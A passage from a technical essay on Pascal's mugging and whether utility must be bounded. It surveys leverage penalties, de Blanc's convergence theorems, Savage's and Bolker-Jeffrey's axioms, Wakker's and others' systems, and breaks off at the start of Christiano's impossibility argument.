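The leverage penalty also fails to bound the total on its own. If the chance of saving N lives for five dollars is exactly 1/N, the five dollars saves one life in expectation. A customer could instead offer a penny for N/500 lives, which has a 500/N chance of working, so the penny also saves one life in expectation. If Pascal considers every possible N, infinitely many hypotheses can each contribute one expected life.

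Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. Let K be the number of bits needed to specify a hypothesis on which N lives are at stake. Its prior probability is then proportional to 2⁻ᴷ/N, and its contribution to the expected number of lives is proportional to

(2⁻ᴷ/N) × N = 2⁻ᴷ

With a suitable code for the hypotheses, the numbers 2⁻ᴷ add up to at most 1, so the expectation is finite. Yudkowsky says only that the sum "should converge", but the calculation shows that it does if utility is proportional to lives and no hypothesis puts infinitely many at stake. Under the combined penalty, the product bound is then a provable property of the agent's beliefs.

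### Adjusting rough estimates

*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, penalises estimates according to how unreliable they are. Karnofsky compares a restaurant that averages 5 stars over three reviews with one that averages 4.75 over 200. For such comparisons, a beer-ranking website adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the overall average of 3.66 stars. By that method, the first restaurant scores 3.97 and the second 4.70.

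Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of an action. Suppose experience suggests that the values of one's actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then estimates that paying the mugger is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. Bayes' rule gives an average of the two means, weighted by the inverse of their variances:

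(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

This is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.001 when X is 1,000, so the mugger's offer is worth less as he claims more.

The adjusted value falls because the error grows with the claim. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 10, the adjusted value would be X/101, and the mugger could raise it without limit. Under this normal prior, expected gains are about 0.4, so the product bound holds comfortably, but an action worth more than 100 units has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴. Making such an action credible would take over 7,000 bits of evidence, so Yudkowsky's worry about strong evidence arises at quite ordinary stakes. Karnofsky also allows for a log-normal prior, under which actions 100 times as valuable as usual need not be far-fetched. But as Weitzman's forecasts showed, uncertainty about the spread of a log-normal distribution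 can make an expectation infinite.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* doubts that everyday decisions can justify so much confidence about a possible sorcerer from another dimension. It favours building the penalty into the prior instead, and giving infinite stakes a probability of zero. An agent with this prior can still accept some long shots. In a close election among N voters, a vote has roughly a 1/N chance of changing a result that matters to about N people, so voting remains worthwhile.

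The obvious complaint is that this is motivated reasoning, because beliefs should come first and decisions second. The author replies that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, is open to the same complaint. If every sequence of 100 coin tosses was equally probable at the start, then even after 99 heads the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half. Learning from experience requires a prior that favours some patterns, and experience can't justify that prior without circularity. One commenter objects that usefulness is too weak a standard, since a prior that favours simplicity everywhere except for one arbitrary complicated hypothesis would also let people learn. The author has no good answer to this. The comparison with Occam's razor shows that Pascal needs some prior that the evidence doesn't justify, but not that he should choose the one with a penalty.

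### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan prefer to leave Pascal's credences unchanged. They offer a "many muggers" defence, modelled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. In their dialogue, a stranger asks how anyone knows that the Boss and the other muggers are working together rather than against each other. Paying might bring an enormous reward, but so might refusing, for reasons nobody has mentioned. Pascal can discount the offered reward if the unmentioned ones are symmetrical with it.

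Yudkowsky rejects a similar proposal, that the mugger is as likely to kill the people as to save them if Pascal pays. The two probabilities need not be equal, and the mugger's words are at least slightly better evidence for one than for the other. At these stakes, even a slight difference matters. Suppose paying has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of gaining 10³⁰ utils and an equal chance of losing as many. The expected gain and expected loss are each 10¹⁴ utils, so they cancel. If the mugger's speech makes the gain more probable by one part in a billion, paying has an expected value of 100,000 utils.

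Cancellation doesn't help with the product bound either, because the event that the mugger delivers the gain has a product of 10¹⁴ whatever Pascal believes about other events. If expected gains and losses are both infinite, their difference is undefined rather than zero. A symmetrical prior can keep a finite expected utility close to zero, but it can't make utility integrable.

### De Blanc's theorems

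Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that a large class of universal priors cannot satisfy the bound unless utility is bounded. In his setting, the agent gives the environment a whole number and gets a whole number back. It knows the results for finitely many inputs and is considering a new input, k. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the data. A function is computable if some program can calculate it for every input.

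The theorem needs two further assumptions. First, there must be a computable function that takes the number of any program in a standard list and returns a positive lower bound on the prior probability of the hypothesis that program describes. The prior itself need not be computable. Second, the absolute value of utility must be at least as large as some unbounded computable function. Any unbounded computable utility function meets this condition. Under these assumptions, the series for the expected utility of choosing k does not converge. Since the series always converges when utility is bounded, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities under these priors if and only if it is bounded.

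The proof finds hypotheses whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks.

1. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for input k, leaving out programs that never finish. B exceeds every computable function f infinitely often. Otherwise f plus some constant c would always exceed B. But a program can use its own number p in the list, so some program outputs f(p) + c. B(p) is then at least f(p) + c, which is a contradiction.
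2. Take the program that produces B(n) and build a new hypothesis from it. The new hypothesis repeats the known data and, for every other input, returns an outcome whose utility is at least B(n) in absolute value. A program can find such an outcome by searching.
3. The construction is mechanical, so a computer can calculate a positive lower limit on the prior probability of each hypothesis built this way. Choose a computable function q(n) large enough that 1/q(n) is no greater than any of these limits for the first n programs.
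4. By step 1, B(n) exceeds q(n) for infinitely many n. Each time, the new hypothesis has a utility of at least B(n) in absolute value and a probability of at least 1/q(n), so its product is at least 1 in absolute value.

The product bound fails for the same reason. The hypotheses are mutually exclusive, so their contributions add up. Among any 2m of them, at least m have utilities of the same sign, and the event that one of those m is true has a product of at least m in absolute value. Since m can be arbitrarily large, no finite bound holds for all such events.

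Yudkowsky's combined penalty also gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, but it satisfies the bound, which is possible because it violates de Blanc's first assumption. To calculate the penalty for a program, a computer would need the size of the reward the program describes. In general it can find this only by running the program, and no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will finish. The combined prior cannot even have a computable lower limit, because de Blanc's theorem would then make the expectation diverge, and the expectation is finite. An agent with an unbounded computable utility function can therefore give some weight to every computable hypothesis and still satisfy the bound, but only if no computer can calculate even a lower limit on its probabilities.

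De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The assumptions are:

- The agent gives positive probability to every computable environment.
- A computable function gives a positive lower limit on each of those probabilities, as before.
- Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions.
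- Utility is "computably unbounded" over the sequences that begin with what the agent has already seen. This means that a program can examine finite beginnings of such sequences and certify minimum utilities for some of them, and that the certified minimums have no upper limit.

De Blanc considers the third assumption the most questionable. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the people themselves.

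Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity, whatever the agent has observed. It is undefined or minus infinity if utility is computably unbounded below, and undefined if utility is computably unbounded in both directions.

The proof uses environments that first reproduce everything the agent has seen and then, whatever the agent does, produce a sequence with an enormous certified utility. Each environment gives the data probability 1, so conditionalizing just divides its prior probability by the overall probability of the data. That divisor is at most 1, so the agent's credence in the environment cannot fall. As in Geweke's and Weitzman's examples, no finite amount of evidence makes the expectation finite, but here the cause is the variety of possible programs rather than uncertainty about a single spread.

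De Blanc lists four ways to avoid his theorem's conclusion: utility that doesn't depend only on perceptions, utility that isn't computable, a smaller set of hypotheses, and bounded utility. The first removes the theorem's premise but does not guarantee a finite expectation. As an example of the second, he proposes using the Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence of perceptions, the length of the shortest program that produces it, as its utility. This utility has no upper limit, but he says its expectation is finite.

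That is true of his sample prior, which gives the i-th program a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, because the i-th program is only about log₂ i bits long. It is false of the more common prior, which gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. Under that prior, most sequences that spell out a whole number n and then stay blank have a complexity of at least about log₂ n and a weight of at least a constant times 1/(n × (log₂ n)²). The product of the two is at least a constant times 1/(n × log₂ n), and the sum of those terms is infinite. An uncomputable utility function may avoid de Blanc's theorem and still violate the product bound.

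### A continuity condition for learning agents

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that has a universal prior over environments and chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the reward with a utility function over whole histories of actions and perceptions. Some of the hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history and then stop. On one reading, the agent has died at that point, so the utility function must cover finite histories as well as infinite ones.

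Utility must be continuous, which means that for any infinite history, the utilities of all histories that share its first n steps must approach its own utility as n grows. This ensures that a best policy exists. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can claim a single reward of 1 − 1/t at step t, it should claim the reward eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

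The continuity condition implies that utility is bounded, because the agent has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. If utility were unbounded, it would have to be unbounded among the histories that begin with at least one of the finitely many possible first steps. Among those histories, it would again be unbounded for some second step, and so on. These steps form an infinite history, and for every n, utility would be unbounded among the histories that share its first n steps. But continuity requires the utilities of those histories to approach the infinite history's own finite utility as n grows, so utility must be bounded.

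For example, suppose an agent perceives a 0 or a 1 at each step, and its utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever comes. This utility has no upper limit, and de Blanc's 2009 theorem applies as long as the agent has seen only 1s. Wyeth and Hutter's condition excludes this function because utility keeps rising the later the first 0 comes, but is zero if it never comes. Their agents therefore satisfy the uniform bound because of their utility functions rather than their beliefs.

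The argument depends on the sets of actions and perceptions being finite. If an agent could perceive any whole number, its utility could equal the first number it perceived, and that function would be continuous but unbounded. Utility can also be bounded without being continuous, as with the agent that keeps waiting for 1 − 1/t, which never gets more than 1.

### Zero credence in divergent gambles

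An agent can violate the product bound without a universal prior. If Pascal has any credence q above zero that he is about to play a genuine St. Petersburg game, the event that he plays it and the first heads comes by toss n has a product of qn. With q = 10⁻³⁰, the product exceeds 1,000 once n is above 10³³. To satisfy the bound, he must give the game zero credence or leave it out of his theory.

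The LessWrong post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes axioms compatible with unbounded utility and deliberately leaves out some divergent games. A commenter, posing as God, offered the post's author one such game for $1,000. It was a version of the St. Petersburg game in which every other payout was a loss, with the payouts going into a "Divine Bank Account". The commenter asked whether the author gave zero credence to this offer and to everything like it.

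The author basically agreed, but preferred to say that such games are outside the scope of utility theory. Probabilities exist within a theory, and the choice of a theory is not itself a bet. Anyone can ask "yes, but what if?" about anything, including the consistency of mathematics. The author compared the excluded games to functions that have no integral. Mathematicians accept that such functions exist without concluding that the real numbers must be bounded.

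The commenter thought this made the problem too easy, like claiming to escape Arrow's theorem about voting by ruling out the elections that cause trouble. Some people, including the commenter, give positive credence to these games and have preferences about them. Excluding the games means either denying that such people have utility functions or ignoring some of their beliefs. The commenter thought bounded utility made better sense of their preferences.

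The author allows the ordinary St. Petersburg game, with its infinite utility, as a "second-class" case, so the exclusion doesn't bound the product even under the author's own rules. The author also says that nobody could offer the game, since covering every possible prize would take infinite resources. The commenter replied, I think correctly, that any positive credence in facing the game is enough to cause the problem.

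Giving the endless game zero credence may restrict Pascal less than it seems, because he can still believe in versions that stop after any finite number of tosses. A version that stops after n tosses has an expected utility of n, so he satisfies the bound if his credences in the different versions fall quickly enough for the average of n to be finite. Any finite run of tosses that the endless game could produce could also come from a version that stops late enough. He will therefore never see a result that his beliefs had ruled out, whereas an agent with a uniform bound might. However, he has to reject the simpler explanation, so even if he found a machine whose rules mentioned no last toss, he would have to be certain that there was one.

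Excluding the St. Petersburg game would not be enough for an agent with one of de Blanc's priors. Each hypothesis in his 2007 proof predicts a single outcome with a finite utility rather than a gamble, and the expectation diverges because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

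## What the axioms of decision theory imply about the bound

In *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, the proposer of the Anti-Mugging Axiom came to think that any decision theory should satisfy it "as a theorem" rather than assume it. This correction matters because decision theorists usually derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences between options. They state axioms that those preferences should satisfy, then prove that any agent whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if maximising expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. Such a result is called a representation theorem.

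The product bound can't be an axiom in a system that derives utility from preferences. *Utility need not be bounded* states that "Utility is constructed from the axioms, so cannot be mentioned within them." Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, makes a related complaint about a statistics textbook by Morris DeGroot. DeGroot first derives utilities from preferences between simple gambles. He then uses those utilities to pick out the gambles with finite expected utility, and applies the rest of his theory to them. Nobody could check this condition from preferences alone, and the same would be true of a product bound added to a finished theory.

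The bound follows from some axioms about preferences that people already accept, and researchers have also found a condition on preferences that has the same effect. Some of the resulting systems set a separate limit for each act, while others set a single limit for all the acts the agent could consider.

### Savage's seventh axiom

The best-known representation theorem is in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage. He describes a decision in terms of states (ways the world might be), consequences (things that might happen to the agent) and acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. For example, if the agent pays Bostrom's mugger, they get a vast number of happy days in the states where the mugger is honest and lose their money in the others. Savage counts every assignment of consequences to states as an act, whether or not anyone could perform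 it.

His axioms, P1 to P7, concern preferences between acts. Four of them matter here:

- **P1.** The agent ranks all acts consistently, from worst to best.
- **P2.** A preference between two acts depends only on the states in which they differ. This is the sure-thing principle.
- **P6.** The states can be divided finely enough that changing an act on one small piece never reverses a strict preference.
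- **P7.** If, given some event, one act is at least as good as every consequence that a second act might yield, then the first act is at least as good as the second, given that event. The same holds with "at most as good".

Savage's axiom P7 sounds harmless. It implies, for example, that if Anna would rather have her bicycle than any of the prizes in a raffle, she should prefer the bicycle to a raffle ticket. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), the first six axioms give probabilities and utilities that match the agent's preferences between acts with finitely many consequences. Savage added P7 to cover acts with infinitely many.

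He did not foresee that utility would then have to be bounded. Wakker credits the discovery to Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, and Savage added a footnote about it to his second edition. The proof supposes that utility has no upper limit and uses a St. Petersburg game.

1. P6 makes it possible to divide the states into events with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Let *f* be an act that yields at least 2ⁿ utils on the nth event, with the prizes improving as n grows. Let *g* be the same act, except that it yields nothing on the first event.
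2. The two acts differ only on the first event, where *f* is better. By P2, the agent strictly prefers *f*.
3. Now shorten *g* by giving the Nth prize on every event after the Nth. On those events, *g* never yields anything worse than the Nth prize, so by P7 and P2 it is at least as good as the shortened act. The shortened act has finitely many consequences and an expected utility of at least N − 1.
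4. N can be as large as we like, so *g* is better than any single consequence. In particular, it is better than every consequence that *f* might yield.
5. By P7, *g* is therefore at least as good as *f*, which contradicts step 2.

A matching argument shows that utility has a lower limit. Bounded utility guarantees the uniform bound, so Savage's axioms imply the stronger form of the product bound, in which a single B covers all events, acts and states of knowledge. Unlike the proposer's version, this form rules out fanaticism.

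It also rules out games that cause no trouble. Suppose the first heads on toss n pays n utils instead of 2ⁿ. The expected utility is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2

and no event has a product above 2. The author of *Utility need not be bounded* finds it unnatural to exclude this game, because the versions that stop after a fixed number of tosses have expected utilities that approach 2. (Savage's axioms do permit a St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2ⁿ dollars, provided that there is some amount of utility which no sum of money can exceed.)

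Anyone who wants to keep unbounded utility has to give up an assumption. P7 is the obvious candidate because the proof uses it twice, but the theory also relies on it twice. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, which adapts Savage's axioms to measurements in quantum mechanics, uses P7 first to show that utility is bounded and then, given that bound, to extend the expected-utility rule to infinite games.

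Without P7, the other six axioms allow unbounded utility. Any act with finitely many consequences still satisfies the product bound, because probability times utility can't exceed the largest absolute utility among its consequences, but no single limit holds for all acts. The agent also has preferences over acts with infinitely many consequences, but those preferences need not follow expected utility.

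The same paper on quantum decisions cites the Bekenstein bound, a limit from physics on how many distinct states a finite region with finite energy can have, as a reason to think that infinite games never arise. But a finite number of possible states can still be enormous, and a mugger needs only one of them to contain a large enough reward.

### Desirability as value divided by probability

Savage also assumes that the utility of a consequence doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, reports an objection to this assumption. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends, but how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely they think they are to get cramp, and how bad the cramp would be depends on how likely they think they are to drown. Every supposed consequence breaks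 down into further possibilities in this way.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in which preferences, probabilities and utilities all apply to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", with no separate set of consequences. The algebra of propositions is *atomless*, meaning that every proposition except the impossible one can be divided into more specific ones. It is also *complete*, meaning that it contains the disjunction ("this or that or …") of any collection of mutually exclusive propositions, even an infinite one.

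Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, gives the standard example of such preferences. The value of a proposition A is the value measure V(A), and its desirability is

desirability(A) = V(A) / P(A)

The agent prefers A to B when A has the higher desirability, which is another name for the conditional utility U(A). Unlike values, which add up, desirabilities average out, so in Anna's case the 7.33 for "sound or worn" lies between the 10 for a sound bicycle and the 2 for a worn one.

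Bolker's theorem runs in the opposite direction, from preferences to P and V. Apart from a consistent ranking of all the propositions other than the impossible one, and a continuity condition, it needs two axioms:

- **Averaging.** Let A and B be propositions that cannot both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, then "A or B" is exactly as good as each.
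- **Impartiality.** Let A and B be mutually exclusive and equally good. Let C exclude both and be better or worse than they are. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then "A or D" is as good as "B or D" for every D that excludes A and B.

The second axiom, impartiality, concerns a test of equal probability. Suppose A and B both have a desirability of 10, C has a desirability of 0, and A and C each have a probability of 0.2. "A or C" then has a desirability of 5. "B or C" also has a desirability of 5 if B's probability is 0.2, but 6/0.8 = 7.5 if B's probability is 0.6. The agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" only when A and B are equally probable, and impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever C is used. Broome considers it a defect that this explanation already assumes expected utility theory, though he thinks one of Savage's axioms has the same defect.

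Impartiality also makes it possible to state the product bound. Bolker shows that averaging and continuity alone give only a more general function, which assigns a number to each pair of a number x and a proposition A. For a fixed A, the function rises with x and equals zero when x is A's desirability. If impartiality also holds, preferences can be represented so that this function is x × P(A) − V(A). Without impartiality, the function may not separate into a probability and a value.

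### The bound as a theorem

In the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, no proposition can have infinite value. Let A be "Pascal plays the St. Petersburg game" and B be "Pascal goes home", and suppose that V(A) is infinite while V(B) is finite. Then "A or B" also has infinite value, and therefore infinite desirability, which makes it as good as A. But the agent prefers A to B, so the averaging axiom requires "A or B" to be worse than A and better than B. Averaging also rules out propositions with a probability of zero, for a similar reason: adding one to A would leave A's desirability unchanged. Broome reports that Bolker defends this second restriction on the grounds that an agent can leave such propositions out.

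So V gives every proposition a finite value, but infinitely many finite values can still lack a common bound. The earlier proof of a common bound split the outcomes into gains and losses, which isn't possible here because there are no ultimate outcomes. Countable additivity is enough by itself to prove the bound. A proposition is *wild* if the values of its parts are unbounded in absolute value. Suppose that the certain proposition, which covers all possibilities, is wild.

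1. Take any wild proposition E. Some part A of it has a value whose size exceeds |V(E)| + 1. The rest of E has value V(E) − V(A), so its size is greater than 1 too.
2. At least one of these two pieces is wild, because any part of E consists of a part of A together with a part of the rest. Set the other piece aside and apply step 1 to the wild one.
3. Repeating this for ever produces an infinite sequence of discarded pieces. They exclude each other, and each has a value whose size is greater than 1.
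4. By countable additivity, the value of their disjunction is the sum of their values. Since the terms don't shrink to zero, they have no finite sum. But V gives every proposition a finite number, so the certain proposition cannot be wild.

So there is some B with |V(E)| ≤ B for every E. After the agent learns X, the product for E becomes V(E and X)/P(X), whose absolute value is at most B/P(X). Only the impossible proposition in the algebra has probability zero, so the product is bounded in every state of knowledge, as the proposer required.

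Utility can still be unbounded, as in the game with prizes of 2ⁿ utils and a coin that lands heads three times out of four. Averaging, impartiality and continuity all allow that game. The contributor's hope for a theory that implies the bound on probability times utility, without bounding utility itself, was therefore justified long before they expressed it.

The theorem also gives a better reason for the bound than avoiding Pascal's mugging. An agent that violates averaging in the way just described thinks that playing the St. Petersburg game is better than going home, but is indifferent between learning that it will play and learning only that it will either play or go home. That seems a mistake whether or not the agent faces a mugger.

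### What the proof depends on

Step 4 fails if values add up only over finitely many propositions at a time. Suppose that, for each n, an agent gives "the first heads comes on toss n" a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and a value of 1, as in the St. Petersburg game, but gives the whole game a value of 0. Finite additivity then requires "the first heads comes after toss n" to have a value of −n, even though every outcome it covers is a prize. Every value is finite, and desirabilities average correctly, but "the first heads comes by toss n" has a value of n, so the product bound fails. Bolker's continuity condition excludes this agent. It requires that if a growing sequence of propositions has a limit that ranks strictly between two other propositions, the members of the sequence must eventually rank between them too.

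A second qualification concerns the size of the limit. Besides the choice of zero and unit, the Bolker-Jeffrey theory allows a further freedom that Savage's does not. The same preferences can have more than one probability function. If P and V represent them, then so do

P′ = cV + dP

V′ = aV + bP

provided that ad − bc is positive, that every possible proposition gets a positive P′, and that the certain proposition gets a P′ of 1. Desirability changes from U to (aU + b)/(cU + d). Broome points out that a suitable choice of these numbers turns any utility function that is unbounded in only one direction into a bounded one.

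For example, with the coin that favours heads, let a = 1, b = 0, and c = d = ¼. The value of the whole game is 3, so the new probabilities still add up to ¼ × 3 + ¼ = 1.

| First heads on toss | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility | Product, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.5625 | 2.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 4 | 0.2344 | 3.2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.0469 | 8 | 0.1055 | 3.56 | 0.375 |
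| 10 | 0.0000029 | 1,024 | 0.00073 | 3.996 | 0.0029 |

On the first description, the agent has a three-in-a-million chance of an enormous prize, while on the second it has a chance of about 1 in 1,400 of a modest one, and every utility is below 4. The agent's preferences between propositions are the same on both descriptions. The preferences of an agent like this, with no unbounded losses, do not determine whether its utility is "really" unbounded, and Broome concludes that "unboundedness need not imply extreme desirability".

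The product is the same on both descriptions. This holds generally, because Broome sets the zero of utility at the desirability of the certain proposition, which leaves only the unit of V to be chosen. Probabilities and utilities can still trade off against each other, but their products can change only by a common factor. So the proposer put the limit on a quantity that preferences determine more firmly than either of its factors. Probabilities are unique only if utility is unbounded in both directions. In that case, the denominator cU + d must stay positive for every U, which forces c to be zero. Broome notes that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey gives an intuitive account of what is special about the preferences of such an agent.

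The theorem also relies on an assumption about which prospects exist. Savage's agent must rank every function from states to consequences, including impossible ones. Broome's example is an act that produces fine weather tomorrow if a certain coin lands heads, although no coin toss can affect the weather. In the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, propositions keep the probabilities that the agent gives them, and combining propositions only makes those probabilities conditional. The theory therefore doesn't let us take a sequence of ever better prizes and assign them probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Fishburn's derivation of a contradiction begins by constructing such a game, so it can't be carried out in this theory.

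This doesn't help an agent that already believes it might be in such a game. Its preferences violate averaging, so the theorem implies only that it has no Bolker-Jeffrey utility function. The restriction also doesn't protect Pascal from the mugger, because the mugger's finite offer is compatible with every axiom.

### Acts as propositions

In Savage's theory, a single limit covers all acts. In the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, an act is a proposition, such as "I pay the mugger", with its own probability and value. Given that the agent performs act A, the product of probability and utility for any event is at most B/P(A). Each act therefore has a limit, but it can be very high for acts that the agent is unlikely to perform.

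Suppose Pascal meets the Reformed Mugger, who grants requests and asks for nothing. Pascal assigns probability 2⁻ⁿ to his making the nth request, and his expected utility given that request is 1.5ⁿ. The requests contribute 0.75 + 0.5625 + … = 3 utils in total, so V is finite. But the expected utilities of the requests have no upper limit, and no request is best. The theorem limits each act separately, without setting a single limit that applies to all acts.

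Critics of the theory have objected strongly to treating acts this way. Broome illustrates the problem with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. If each has a 90 per cent chance of matching the other, acting nicely has a desirability of 4.5 and acting nastily has one of 1.6, although acting nastily gives a twin more whatever the other does. Acting nicely is more desirable under the theory because it is good evidence that the other twin will act nicely too, even though it has no influence on her.

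Broome accepts that this may be a serious weakness in a theory of decision. He defends the theory as an account of valuation, arguing that it would be better for you if you acted nicely, whatever you ought to do. On that reading, the theorem limits how much each possibility can contribute to the goodness of a prospect. An agent that chooses by the causal effects of its acts needs a separate guarantee for each act, which systems closer to Savage's can provide.

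### Savage's axioms with fewer acts

Wakker attributes bounded utility to the requirement that the agent rank *all* acts, rather than to P6 or P7. If utility is unbounded, some acts have infinite or undefined expected utility, and he knows of no sensible way to order these completely.

Toulet (1986), in *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions*, had already relaxed that requirement. Her model follows Savage's approach but drops the complete ordering to admit the unbounded utility functions that people often use in practical decisions. Wakker knows of no other attempt, for choices under uncertainty, to extend preferences to acts whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. Her axioms depend on which acts "may be compared", but he thinks she hasn't formally defined this in a way that fits her results. He also finds it unclear how the model would handle utility that is unbounded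 in both directions. If the model does cover acts with infinite expected utility, the product bound fails for those acts and can hold at most for each of the others separately.

Wakker's own solution leaves those acts out. The agent must rank every step act, which is his term for an act with finitely many consequences. It may also rank any collection of other acts, as long as they meet two conditions.

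The first is that the agent finds each act exactly as good as some step act. The second is *truncation-continuity*. Truncating an act from above means replacing every consequence better than a chosen one with the chosen one, and truncating it from below means doing the same to every worse consequence. Truncation-continuity requires that if the agent prefers an act to a step act, it still does after some truncation of the act from above. If it prefers the step act, it must still do so after some truncation of the act from below.

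The game with the coin that favours heads passes. Its expected utility is 3, and capping the prizes at 1,024 utils lowers this to about 2.998, so an agent that prefers the game to a sure 2.99 utils also prefers the capped game.

The St. Petersburg game fails the first condition. Capping its prizes at 2ᴺ utils gives an expected utility of N + 1. As N grows, this has no upper limit, so the full game is better than any step act and not equal in value to any of them. The Pasadena game is harder to exclude because an agent might value it at exactly 0.69 utils, but that valuation violates truncation-continuity. Capping the game's gains leaves its infinite expected losses unchanged, so every capped version is worse than any step act. The agent therefore prefers the original game to a sure 0.5 utils but doesn't prefer any capped version to that sure amount.

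Every remaining act has finite expected gains and finite expected losses, so each satisfies the product bound. Wakker has in effect found a version of the bound that mentions only preferences, which the proposer lacked. It can be checked without first knowing the agent's probabilities or utilities. It does not require countable additivity, because finite expected gains and losses limit the products directly. Wakker gives a further condition on preferences that is equivalent to countable additivity.

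Wakker's system admits any distribution of utility with a finite first moment, meaning that the average size of the utility is finite. This includes the normal distribution. If an act's utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, its expected gains are about 0.4s, which is the smallest limit that holds for that act. The agent may rank acts with every value of s, so no single limit holds for all of them. To make sure that his axioms do not imply bounded utility, as Savage's do, Wakker constructs an explicit example in which the consequences are the real numbers and the utility of each number is the number itself.

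He acknowledges that this is somewhat circular, because whether an act belongs among those the agent ranks depends on the agent's preferences about it and its truncations. He removes the circularity by building up the collection in stages, starting with step acts and then adding bounded acts, acts unbounded in one direction, and finally acts unbounded in both. At each stage he uses only preferences from earlier stages.

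### Infinite utility as a second-class case

A system of axioms can also allow unbounded utility without bounding the product of probability and utility. *Utility need not be bounded* announces axioms that, like Wakker's, begin with acts that have finitely many consequences and add infinite acts as limits of these. According to the introduction to the revised paper, the theories of Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, Nash, Marschak and Savage share a defect in handling infinite games that makes their utilities bounded. The author claims that every model of Savage's axioms also satisfies the new ones, with the same probabilities and utilities.

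Unlike Wakker, the author keeps the St. Petersburg game, so the bound on probability times utility does not follow from the paper's axioms. It holds only for acts with finite utility, and separately for each of them.

Allowing infinite utility makes some games hard to rank. The Petrograd game is the St. Petersburg game with every prize raised by one util, yet the author's system ranks the two equally. A commenter described a choice between two gambles. The first gives a three-in-four chance of playing Petrograd and a one-in-four chance of playing St. Petersburg, and the second reverses those odds. The system ranks these equally too, though the first looks better. The commenter wanted to distinguish such games using surreal numbers, which include many different infinite quantities. The author replied that mathematicians still seemed to lack a good way to integrate over surreal numbers.

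The author also concedes that P2 must fail. Suppose a coin toss pays 10 utils on heads under one act and 5 under another. If both acts pay nothing on tails, the first is better. If both lead to a St. Petersburg game on tails, both have infinite utility and neither is better, although they still differ only on heads. Averaging excludes infinite values because they cause this same loss of discrimination. An agent that wants P2 or averaging to hold everywhere must exclude the St. Petersburg game, which removes this system's only exception to the product bound.

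The author's claims warrant some caution. The author acknowledged in the original post that a few details of the proofs were missing, but later filled them in and put a four-page version online after a couple of journals rejected the paper.

| System | Can utility be unbounded? | Does the product bound hold? | What the system excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage, P1 to P7 | No | Yes, with one limit for all acts and all states of knowledge | Every act with unbounded utility, even if its expectation is finite |
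| Savage, P1 to P6 | Yes | Yes for each act with finitely many consequences, with no limit across acts | Any guarantee about acts with infinitely many consequences |
| Bolker and Jeffrey | Yes | Yes, with a limit for each state of knowledge and each act, but none across acts | Propositions with infinite value or zero probability, and gambles constructed at will |
| Toulet | Yes | At most for each act with finite expected utility | A complete ranking of all acts |
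| Wakker | Yes | Yes for each act, with no limit across acts | Acts with infinite or undefined expected utility |
| *Utility need not be bounded* | Yes | Only for each act with finite utility | Games with undefined utility, such as Pasadena |

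## The case for bounding utility itself

Wakker's axioms and the Bolker-Jeffrey theory both imply the product bound without bounding utility, but only by excluding some prospects. Savage's agent ranks every act and must have bounded utility. A critic can therefore call the product bound a half-measure, because it holds only when certain gambles are excluded. On this view, the underlying problem is unbounded utility, as an agent would discover if it tried to rank those gambles too.

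### A gamble that is better than itself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a short proof in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. He doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. He needs only three assumptions:

- **Antisymmetry.** The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that the agent would rather have an even chance of the next outcome, and otherwise a fixed baseline, than the present outcome for certain.
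- **Dominance.** If every part of a mixture of prospects is swapped for something the agent prefers, the agent prefers the new mixture, even if there are infinitely many parts.

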